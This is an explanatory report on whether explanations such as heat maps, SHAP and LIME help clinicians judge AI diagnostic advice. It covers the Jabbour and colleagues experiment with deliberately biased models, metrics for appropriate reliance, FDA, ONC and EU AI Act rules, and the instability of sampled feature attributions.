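*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of explanations for faulty AI advice. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

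Each participant read nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause. Two cases had no AI prediction, to establish a baseline. Six had AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' images.

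The biased models relied on features that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. In Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, described a model that was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients. Its heat map highlighted body fat. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that pointed to low bone density in patients over 80. An attentive clinician could have seen from such a heat map that something was wrong.

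Physician's Weekly (2023) gives the baseline accuracy and the change from it in each condition. Adding the two gives the accuracies below.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
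| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they received biased AI advice without an explanation, and by 9.1 points when they received the same advice with one (the last row). Both falls are measured against a baseline with no AI, so the 9.1 points combine the effect of the bad advice with the effect of the explanation. The explanation's own effect is the difference between the two biased conditions, an improvement of 2.3 points before rounding, which was not statistically significant.

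The heat maps therefore did not protect clinicians from most of the damage done by bad advice, even when the maps highlighted something plainly irrelevant. They may have had a small protective effect, since a non-significant result does not prove that the true effect is zero. The experiment does not show that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept bad advice. With the standard model, too, most of the 4.4-point gain came from the prediction, and the explanation added only 1.5 points.

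Written cases are an artificial test. Clinicians who used a faulty tool every day would notice some of its errors, and *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research in which trust in automated systems fell quickly after errors and was hard to restore. Clinicians who see only six predictions have little chance to learn this way. Neither do clinicians in the first weeks after a hospital installs a tool, when many people expect explanations to be most useful.

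### Measuring appropriate reliance

A single accuracy figure may not show whether clinicians followed good advice or bad advice. Two measures separate these cases. Correct advice followed is the share of correct recommendations that clinicians accept, and wrong advice rejected is the share of wrong recommendations that they override. A clinician who relied on the tool perfectly would score 100% on both, while one who accepted everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

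Suppose a doctor receives advice on 100 patients, and the advice is right for 80 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that she decides correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice and incorrectly whenever she rejects correct advice. These invented results show what could happen when the hospital adds explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
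| Correct advice followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

Explanations can raise a clinician's trust and accuracy while making her less likely to catch the tool's errors. For example, she might override good advice 12 fewer times but accept bad advice 5 more times. If the 12 avoided mistakes were unnecessary blood tests and the 5 added ones were missed heart attacks, her patients would be worse off even though she made fewer mistakes overall.

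The total also depends on how often the tool is right. If p is the share of advice that is correct, a the share of correct advice followed, and r the share of wrong advice rejected, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

With these figures, explanations raise her accuracy only if the tool is right more than 62.5% of the time. If it were right for half the patients, her accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%. A tool that is reliable on average can easily be that inaccurate for a particular group, such as the overweight patients in Sjoding's example. Explanations could then improve a hospital's overall results and still harm those patients.

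Researchers should also record what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. A doctor who had already diagnosed pneumonia isn't relying on a tool that then suggests pneumonia, but a simple count of agreements would include her among those who followed its advice.

A study that tests only correct advice cannot measure how often clinicians reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it has this limitation, because all the advice in its cases was correct. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians follow advice more often will tend to raise accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge the advice.

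Among the 51 imaging studies, only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of an AI's predictions in a test that included deliberately misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed, while their trust did not change. These studies are small, but they give little support to the idea that explanations protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes.

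### Comparing kinds of explanation

A randomised experiment in 2022 tested two kinds of explanation, with both correct and incorrect advice, on 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine). Each physician read eight chest X-rays and then saw a diagnosis for each from a simulated AI tool, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

Some physicians saw a box around the part of the image behind the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with their patient's. Their diagnostic accuracy was as follows:

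| AI advice | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes gave a clear advantage when the advice was correct. The small disadvantage when it was incorrect could easily be chance, because the experiment included few incorrect cases. With either explanation, physicians who received wrong advice reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. They may have rejected the wrong advice more often than that, since a physician can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another.

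The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the advice, treating faster agreement as a sign that they relied on it without checking. Physicians agreed faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so a questionnaire about their opinions would not have revealed the change in their behaviour.

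Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the experiment tested the effect of plausible explanations, not of any method for producing faithful ones. Because no group received advice without an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether boxes made physicians rely too much on the tool or comparison images made them rely on it too little.

No kind of explanation has yet proved best across tasks. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations by example, including counterfactuals, have the most consistent record, but the results above fit poorly with that conclusion. Their view is reasonable, since a doctor who has to compare cases does some thinking of her own, whereas she can look at a highlighted region and simply agree. But their strongest evidence is a randomised experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual images to heat maps.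 Another study in their review found an encouraging but modest rise in accuracy, from 78.8% to 80.9%, when 16 clinicians saw similar cases. In Brown and colleagues' study, clinicians preferred attributions to counterfactuals.

The format of a language model's output also affects how clinicians rely on it. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment in radiology by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues. Radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and they relied on it more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Its familiarity may have made the list more persuasive without making it easier to check.

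### Novices and experts

People with less training in a task gain more from good advice. Rosenbacke describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists read X-rays with or without explanatory annotations. The annotations made the non-radiologists more accurate but did not significantly help the radiologists. Neither group became noticeably more confident in its diagnoses. The study's title specifies "correct explainable AI advice", so its result covers only cases where clinicians should follow the tool.

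Novices, who most need the tool, may also be more vulnerable to bad advice because they are worse at telling when it is wrong. In the experiment with 220 physicians, participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from −4 to +4. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than incorrect advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher.

The benefit of a box over a comparison image also depended on the tool's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists benefited from boxes only when that confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. One explanation is that novices are easily swayed by high stated confidence, while experts want specific evidence when it is low. Three quarters of the participants were still in residency, so "expert" here means someone trained in radiology, not necessarily someone with long experience.

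Explanations can help even experts. In the study that showed clinicians similar cases, specialists benefited most. To find out who will benefit from an explanation, a hospital probably has to test it on the staff who will use it and include some wrong advice in the test.

### Why an explanation may not expose an error

Rosenbacke describes interviews by Naiseh and colleagues in which some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed redundant or took too long, while others used them to confirm what they already thought. In a later study by the same team, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

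*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in which intensive care physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were safe and others unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This is understandable, since a physician who hasn't realised that the advice is dangerous has no particular reason to study the explanation.

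Clinicians who do look at explanations may misunderstand them. When 27 ophthalmologists examined six types of AI output, they often overestimated how well they understood them. Lack of knowledge about AI may also have contributed to Jabbour and colleagues' results. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the study's participants were unaware that models can be systematically biased. A clinician who sees a highlight on body fat, but doesn't know that a model can learn a false association, might assume the model has found something subtle.

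Explanations often lack the information that would expose a model's error. Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not how the network used them. On an X-ray of a patient with fluid in the lungs from heart failure, a map can highlight the right area while the model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia. The doctor sees that the highlighted area is sensible and may find the wrong diagnosis more convincing as a result.

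*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit in interviews with radiologists who used AI to stage cancer (judge how far it has spread). One explanation format helped them check individual lesions, but not the reasoning that led from the lesions to a stage. They put the most trust in a format that resembled their own clinical reasoning. Another format revealed errors in the overall decision, but it was abstract and hard to read, and often reduced their trust.

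Some designers therefore try to make clinicians think before they accept advice. A "judicial" format tested with ten clinicians presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, deliberately creating a conflict like the one clinicians face when two explanation methods disagree. Accuracy improved, and trust matched the quality of the advice more closely. However, the extra thought takes time, and the clinicians in Naiseh's interviews skipped explanations because reading them slowed their work.

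Afroogh and colleagues instead favour having experts systematically check a tool's predictions against real outcomes and certify its performance. This would have caught the failure of Epic's sepsis model. But a certificate describes performance over many patients, and a doctor with an unusual patient still has to decide whether this prediction is wrong. Explanations might help her if they gave her something she could check for herself, as the lesion maps apparently did.

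## What health regulators require, and why many doubt explanations as evidence

Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect clinicians to understand an AI tool well enough to question its advice. But neither the FDA nor the EU generally requires developers to provide feature attributions in order to sell a tool, and much of what they want developers to disclose is about the tool's data and test results. Some researchers would rely almost entirely on validation. Others reply that patients and doctors also need reasons for a tool's advice, however good its test results are.

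### When software escapes FDA review

Since 2016, US law has excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device, and developers can sell this software without the FDA's authorisation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency published on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, sets out how it interprets the law. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

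1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
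4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance on them is not binding, and a developer may find another way to meet them.

The rule about images excludes every tool that reads X-rays or scans, however good its saliency maps are. About three quarters of the AI devices on the FDA's list are in radiology, so explanations make no difference to the legal status of most devices on the list. A "pattern" means repeated measurements. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device.

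The FDA also reads "recommendations" narrowly. Software may offer a list of options, ranked or unranked, but giving a specific diagnosis or instruction normally makes it a device. The agency relaxed this position in January 2026 and does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington points out that the agency did not explain how developers should tell when only one option is appropriate.

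### What clinicians must be able to review

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure, in the software itself or (for all but the last) in its labelling:

| Subject | Recommended disclosure |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, the professionals who should use the software and the patients it is for |
| Inputs | The medical information the software needs, why it is relevant, how staff should obtain it and how good the data must be |
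| Method, data and validation | A plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies |
| The individual patient | Relevant facts about this patient, and unknowns such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values |

These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. The description of the data should let a doctor judge whether the patients in it resemble her own. The FDA also wants developers to put the most useful information first, since too much detail can make a review harder.

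The FDA does not mention feature attributions, SHAP or saliency maps anywhere in the guidance. It does think clinicians benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to their patient, for example how her data matched the criteria in a guideline. It comes closest to attributions in an example about software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites and described its purpose and users, but the FDA still classes the software as a device. Clinicians could not tell exactly which inputs it considered or whether its validation data were independent of its development data, and they had no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

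A feature attribution or an interpretable model could supply those key variables, and a general statement of which inputs matter most might be enough. The FDA's guidance includes no test for whether a list of key variables is faithful or stable, although the agency's own scientists have proposed tests for explanations.

No amount of disclosure can exempt software for urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review a recommendation, and that time pressure increases automation bias. The clinician may then follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Until 2026 the agency denied urgent tools the exemption through its reading of "recommendations", and critics objected that the statute contained no such limit. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support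 Software, Final Guidance* that the agency now considers urgency under independent review instead. Covington expects little practical change and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

The FDA's examples show roughly where the boundary is. Software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall under the relaxed policy. The same software is a device if it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

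Two more of the agency's examples, a list of treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease and a sepsis alert, show how the whole test works.

| Criterion | Kidney treatment list | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met |
| Medical information | Met: uses the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics | Met: uses the patient's medical information |
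| Recommendations to a professional | Met: offers a list of options | Not met: gives a specific diagnostic output or directive |
| Independent review | Met: names the guidelines, shows how the patient fits their criteria and reports missing data | Not met: supports a time-critical decision |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

The nurse's ward alert would also be a device. The FDA gives a very similar example of software that detects deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, and the hourly readings in that example also count as a pattern. Listing three inputs under her alert does not change its classification.

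The kidney list qualifies easily because its reasoning consists of published criteria that a doctor could apply herself. A black-box model with hundreds of inputs is a harder case, because even if its developer disclosed the training data and every validation result, a doctor still could not check how the patient's data led to the recommendation. The FDA lists AI techniques among the methods a developer might describe, but Covington complains that the agency does not directly address how an AI product could qualify.

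For exempt software, the clinician's review replaces the FDA's. This is reasonable if clinicians can recognise a bad recommendation when they have time to examine it. The experiments on faulty AI advice suggest that they often cannot, at least when the explanation is a heat map. Those experiments did not test the fuller disclosure that the agency recommends, which might work better. The agency accepts that some developers may need usability tests to check whether their disclosure enables clinicians to review a recommendation.

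### Explainability for regulated devices

The FDA published separate guidance for AI tools that are devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. Researchers sometimes describe the agency's position on such devices as though it were a legal duty. For example, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* that FDA guidance and the EU AI Act "require" decision support to be auditable, meaning that an organisation can show how the tool reached a decision and why the process deserves trust.

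This is too strong a description of the 2025 guidance. In July 2026 the FDA still labelled it a draft and "Not for implementation", and it contains only non-binding recommendations. A manufacturer does not break the law by departing from what it recommends about explainability.

Lawyers' summaries of the FDA's draft guidance stress transparency, which is different from explainability. DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists transparency alongside bias, data quality and human factors as a criterion for manufacturers' submissions. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the FDA as encouraging clear labels that explain what the AI does, its limits and how to use it. A manufacturer can write such a label without explaining why the AI produced any particular output.

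### Disclosure rules for health record software

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

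ONC's HTI-1 rule introduced disclosure duties for predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these tools, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Developers did not have to include such tools in their products, but those who did had to give users enough information to judge whether the tools were fair, valid, effective and safe.

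HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the items, which the rule calls source attributes. They include the developer, the source of funding, the intended use, out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether the tool uses demographic data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide them in plain language. People often call the result a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. HTI-1's source attributes described the model and its testing in general, but did not explain why a particular patient received a high score.

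ONC has now abolished these duties in a further rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), it removes all source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that it also ends annual reviews of the information. Developers may still have duties under FDA rules, anti-discrimination law and contracts with their customers, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes.

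Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the duties. Model cards were probably more useful to the hospital staff who choose and test models than to doctors, so even if ONC is right that few doctors consulted them while treating patients, that is a poor measure of their value to those staff. Since most hospitals with predictive AI get models from their record supplier, many now depend on the information that supplier volunteers or that they can negotiate. The change also weakens the case for relying on validation, because a hospital cannot assess test results it has not seen.

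### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, "where applicable", describe its capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On a plain reading, a developer whose system has no such capability has nothing to describe there, but would still have to show that hospitals can interpret the output.

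Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. It mentions interpretation tools as an example of what could help. The wording leaves room for a hospital to argue that validated risk scores and good training satisfy both articles, and for a regulator to answer that nobody can interpret a score correctly without knowing what produced it.

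Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives individuals a right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, if the decision was based on the system's output, significantly affects her, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses in Annex III, with one exception, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient could therefore invoke it if an emergency triage system ranked her low, but normally not if a diagnostic device misread her scan. Even where the right applies, explaining the decision may not require an attribution for the model's score.

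In 2026 the EU passed an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. In the meantime, AI devices must still comply with EU device law, which already requires clinical evidence. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. Manufacturers would have to meet them only once later rules under device law included them.

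Some lawyers find a right to explanation in an older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) describe the long dispute over this reading in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. The regulation's clearest reference to explaining an individual decision is in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that European fundamental rights rule out black boxes that make medical decisions on their own, but not black boxes that advise a doctor.

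### The case for relying on validation

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus, nor any movement towards one. The most prominent opponent of a requirement, the philosopher Alex John London, argued in a 2019 paper that the results of rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. A common example in this debate is lithium, which doctors prescribe because it works, not because they know how it works. London also warns that convincing theories can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

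In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to achieve safety and trust. Boris Babic and colleagues object in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that a post-hoc explanation is produced after the model's decision and may not give the actual reason for it. They argue that regulators should focus on whether a tool is safe and effective.

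One reply is that every scientific explanation simplifies. The ideal gas law doesn't describe any real gas exactly, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. Blackman and Veerapen accept this reply, although they side with London overall. But physicists know when the gas law fails and by roughly how much, so the comparison supports only explanation methods whose errors researchers have measured.

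Other critics question the comparison with drugs. A drug that works in a trial will usually work in other hospitals, but a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. This happened to Epic's sepsis model and to a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, which had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. These failures are good evidence against trusting a single trial, but they support more local testing rather than explanations.

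Opponents of a requirement also argue that it would cost accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen put this mathematically. If A is the set of all possible models for a task and E is the subset that people can explain, then

$$\max_{m \in E} \text{performance}(m) \le \max_{m \in A} \text{performance}(m)$$

The best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall, but this matters little in practice because the difference may be zero, and nobody knows how close a given developer has come to the best possible model. In the Yale data, NEWS did better than Epic's index but worse than eCARTv5. The limit is also irrelevant to post-hoc explanations. Adding SHAP values to a model leaves its predictions unchanged, so accuracy suffers only if the explanations lead clinicians to worse decisions.

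Defenders of explainable models add that simpler models may work better in new settings, because they are less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Blackman and Veerapen answer that developers can prevent such overfitting by testing on data they held back. Such testing works for patients from the same source as the training data, but it would not have revealed the lighting problem in Thailand.

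### Consent and the right to contest

Some authors argue that patients cannot give informed consent to care that nobody can explain to them. The usual answer is that consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment works. A patient can agree to take lithium once she knows its likely benefits and risks. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors regularly treat conditions whose cause is unknown, or that they diagnosed only by excluding the alternatives, and that writers on AI do not object to consent in those cases.

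This answer is convincing for diagnosis but less so for treatment advice, because a ranking of treatments depends on which outcomes the software is designed to favour. If it favours longer survival and the patient cares more about staying independent, she needs to know that before she agrees. She could learn this from a general statement of the software's goal, but not from a list of influential inputs. She is entitled to more information than a success rate, but not necessarily to a post-hoc explanation.

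The argument from fairness is stronger. Patients should be able to challenge a decision against them, especially when a hospital is allocating something scarce, and that is difficult without knowing the reasons. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a person who makes the final decision can give her own reasons, even if a black box advised her. Their reply works for a doctor who weighed a score against everything else she knew, but an official who allocates places in a programme by simply taking the patients with the highest scores has no reasons of her own to give.

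In such cases the decision-maker owes the patient an explanation of the score, much as US credit law requires lenders to give their reasons for refusing a loan. The explanation must also be faithful to how the model produced the score. If a patient is told that her kidney function counted against her when the model actually relied on her age, she may spend weeks getting the test repeated and contesting the wrong factor.

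### Finding errors

Defenders of explainability often cite a model that predicted how severe a patient's pneumonia would become. It treated asthma as protective because hospitals had given the asthma patients in its training data intensive care, and they had done well as a result. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go without such care would have endangered patients with asthma.

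London replies that the model had correctly learned the risk of death under normal care, and that with data on treatments it would also have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. He is probably right, but somebody first has to notice that the treatment data are missing. Routine validation probably wouldn't reveal this, because the patients in the test data would have received the same intensive care, making the low scores for asthma look accurate. A test that measured what happened to patients after doctors acted on the scores would reveal the problem, but some patients might have been harmed by then. A developer who could see that asthma lowered the score might have found the problem sooner.

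The asthma case, like the patient identification number in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, mostly supports giving explanations to developers and hospital data teams. It gives less support for showing them at the bedside, given the results of the experiments on faulty advice.

Bouzinier and colleagues propose checking a tool's logic before anyone uses it. In their system for classifying genetic variants, experts label each rule with the kind of evidence it may use, and software rejects any rule that uses another kind. The system can also show which rule settled a variant's classification. Checking rules in advance is a stronger safeguard than a post-hoc explanation because it prevents the use of unsuitable evidence instead of revealing it later. However, the system is a proof of concept that handles only yes-or-no rules, so it cannot yet check a risk score like the one on the ward. Bouzinier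 and colleagues also acknowledge that a rule can pass every check and still reflect poor clinical judgement.

### Accountability

A doctor who uses a black-box system may later have to defend her decision in court. Some writers cited in Blackman and Veerapen's review fear that she could not explain why the system's advice seemed reasonable or, if she overrode it, what was wrong with it. Doctors might then follow the software simply to avoid blame.

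Blackman and Veerapen answer that a court asks whether the doctor's whole decision process was reasonable, and that the software's output is only one part of that process. Other authors in the review think that expert witnesses would learn more from the training data, validation results and regulatory records than from a technical explanation. This seems right for deciding whether the product was defective, but those sources are less helpful for working out why a particular doctor accepted a particular piece of advice.

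Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors can responsibly use advice without knowing its full basis. They compare black boxes to clinical guidelines, in which about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison leaves out the fact that a guideline panel can publish its reasoning, which lets a doctor identify a step that does not apply to her patient. With a black box, she cannot identify a faulty step, though she can point out that her patient differs from those in the validation study if she has access to it.

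A feature attribution might fill this gap if it were good evidence of what the model computed. Suppose a doctor copies the three inputs listed under an alert into the patient's notes as her reason for acting. The patient's lawyers could rerun the same explanation method on the same data. If the second list contained different inputs, the notes would still record what the doctor saw, but they would be weak evidence of why the software issued the alert.

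## Why repeated runs and small changes give different explanations

If a patient's lawyers rerun a hospital's explanation software on the same model and data, they may get a different list of important inputs, because many explanation methods draw random samples. The list can also change if one of the patient's readings changes slightly or if the lawyers use different settings from the hospital's. Experiments have found that such changes are common, though much more so in some datasets than in others. One critic argues that unstable explanations mostly accompany predictions that nobody should use.

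### Random sampling in SHAP

In the ward example with two inputs, averaging over the two possible orders gave exact Shapley values of 20 points for lactate and 15 for respiratory rate. Suppose the software instead averages over four orders drawn at random. Lactate gets 15 of the 35 points when it comes first and 25 when it comes second.

| Draws with lactate first | Probability | Points to lactate | Points to respiratory rate |
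|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 1/16 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 of 4 | 4/16 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 of 4 | 6/16 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 of 4 | 4/16 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 of 4 | 1/16 | 15 | 20 |

Although respiratory rate has a lower exact value than lactate, it ranks higher with probability 1/16 and ties with probability 4/16. Increasing the number of draws to 16 lowers the chance that it ranks higher to about 1%. But the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so separating inputs with similar scores takes many draws. If the exact values were half a point apart instead of five, and the individual draws varied as much as before, the software would need about 100 times as many draws to rank them equally reliably.

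Real software computes such a small case exactly. The problem arises when a model has many inputs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a common version of SHAP that examined up to 1,024 combinations of inputs. This limit covers every combination for a model with ten inputs, but less than 2% of the 65,536 combinations for a model with 16.

SHAP software usually samples patients as well. To treat a patient's lactate as unknown, it replaces her value with the values of other patients and averages the model's predictions:

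$$v(S) = \text{average over background patients } Z \text{ of } f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})$$

The inputs in S keep the patient's own values, and the others come from a background patient Z. Developers often use a background sample of 100 patients, the number in SHAP's own tutorials. If the sample includes several people with very high lactate, the patient's lactate looks less unusual and gets a lower score. A second sample of 100 could raise the score again. This can happen even with two inputs, so working through every combination of inputs does not guarantee a repeatable explanation.

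### Random sampling in LIME

Breeden (2025), in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, writes LIME's calculation as

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \bigl(f(z_i) - \beta^{\top} z_i\bigr)^2, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - x\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where x is the patient, each z is one of the random variations on her data, f is the model, and β holds the weights that the clinician sees. The kernel width σ determines how quickly a variation loses influence as it becomes less like the patient. If the model were itself a weighted sum, any adequate set of variations would give the same β. Most black-box models are curved, and the straight line that fits a curve best depends on which points LIME has drawn.

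LIME often displays only a few inputs, so the differences can affect which ones appear. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME many times on a single case and found that the selected inputs varied. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies another source of randomness in standard LIME, which sorts numerical inputs into ranges and then draws random values from within each range.

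Most of LIME's running time goes on obtaining predictions from the black-box model, so the obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer variations. According to *BayLIME* (2020), this makes repeated runs agree even less. A developer can fix the random seed so that every run gives the same list, but this only hides the disagreement, since a different seed might have given a different list.

### Small changes in the patient's data

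When the ward patient's heart rate rose by one beat per minute and lactate dropped from first to third on her list, the scores might have changed from 20 points to 8 for lactate, from 15 to 23 for respiratory rate, and from 10 to 14 for blood pressure. The three scores add up to 45 both times.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of this sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate. It is the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input, among all inputs within a small distance ε of the original:

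$$\hat L(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert x - x'\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

E(x) is the list of scores for input x, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. In the example, the scores moved by √(12² + 8² + 4²), or about 15 points, for one extra heartbeat per minute. There is no universal threshold for a good value, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing explanation methods on the same data.

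LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between very similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly. An image classifier identified it as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after, but the two saliency maps looked very different.

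LIME and SHAP generally did worse than gradient-based methods, but some of this gap may come from random sampling. If LIME gives two different answers for the same patient, it will also give different answers for two almost identical patients, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between them gives a very large ratio. The measure also uses the neighbour with the largest ratio, which may be unlike any patient on a ward.

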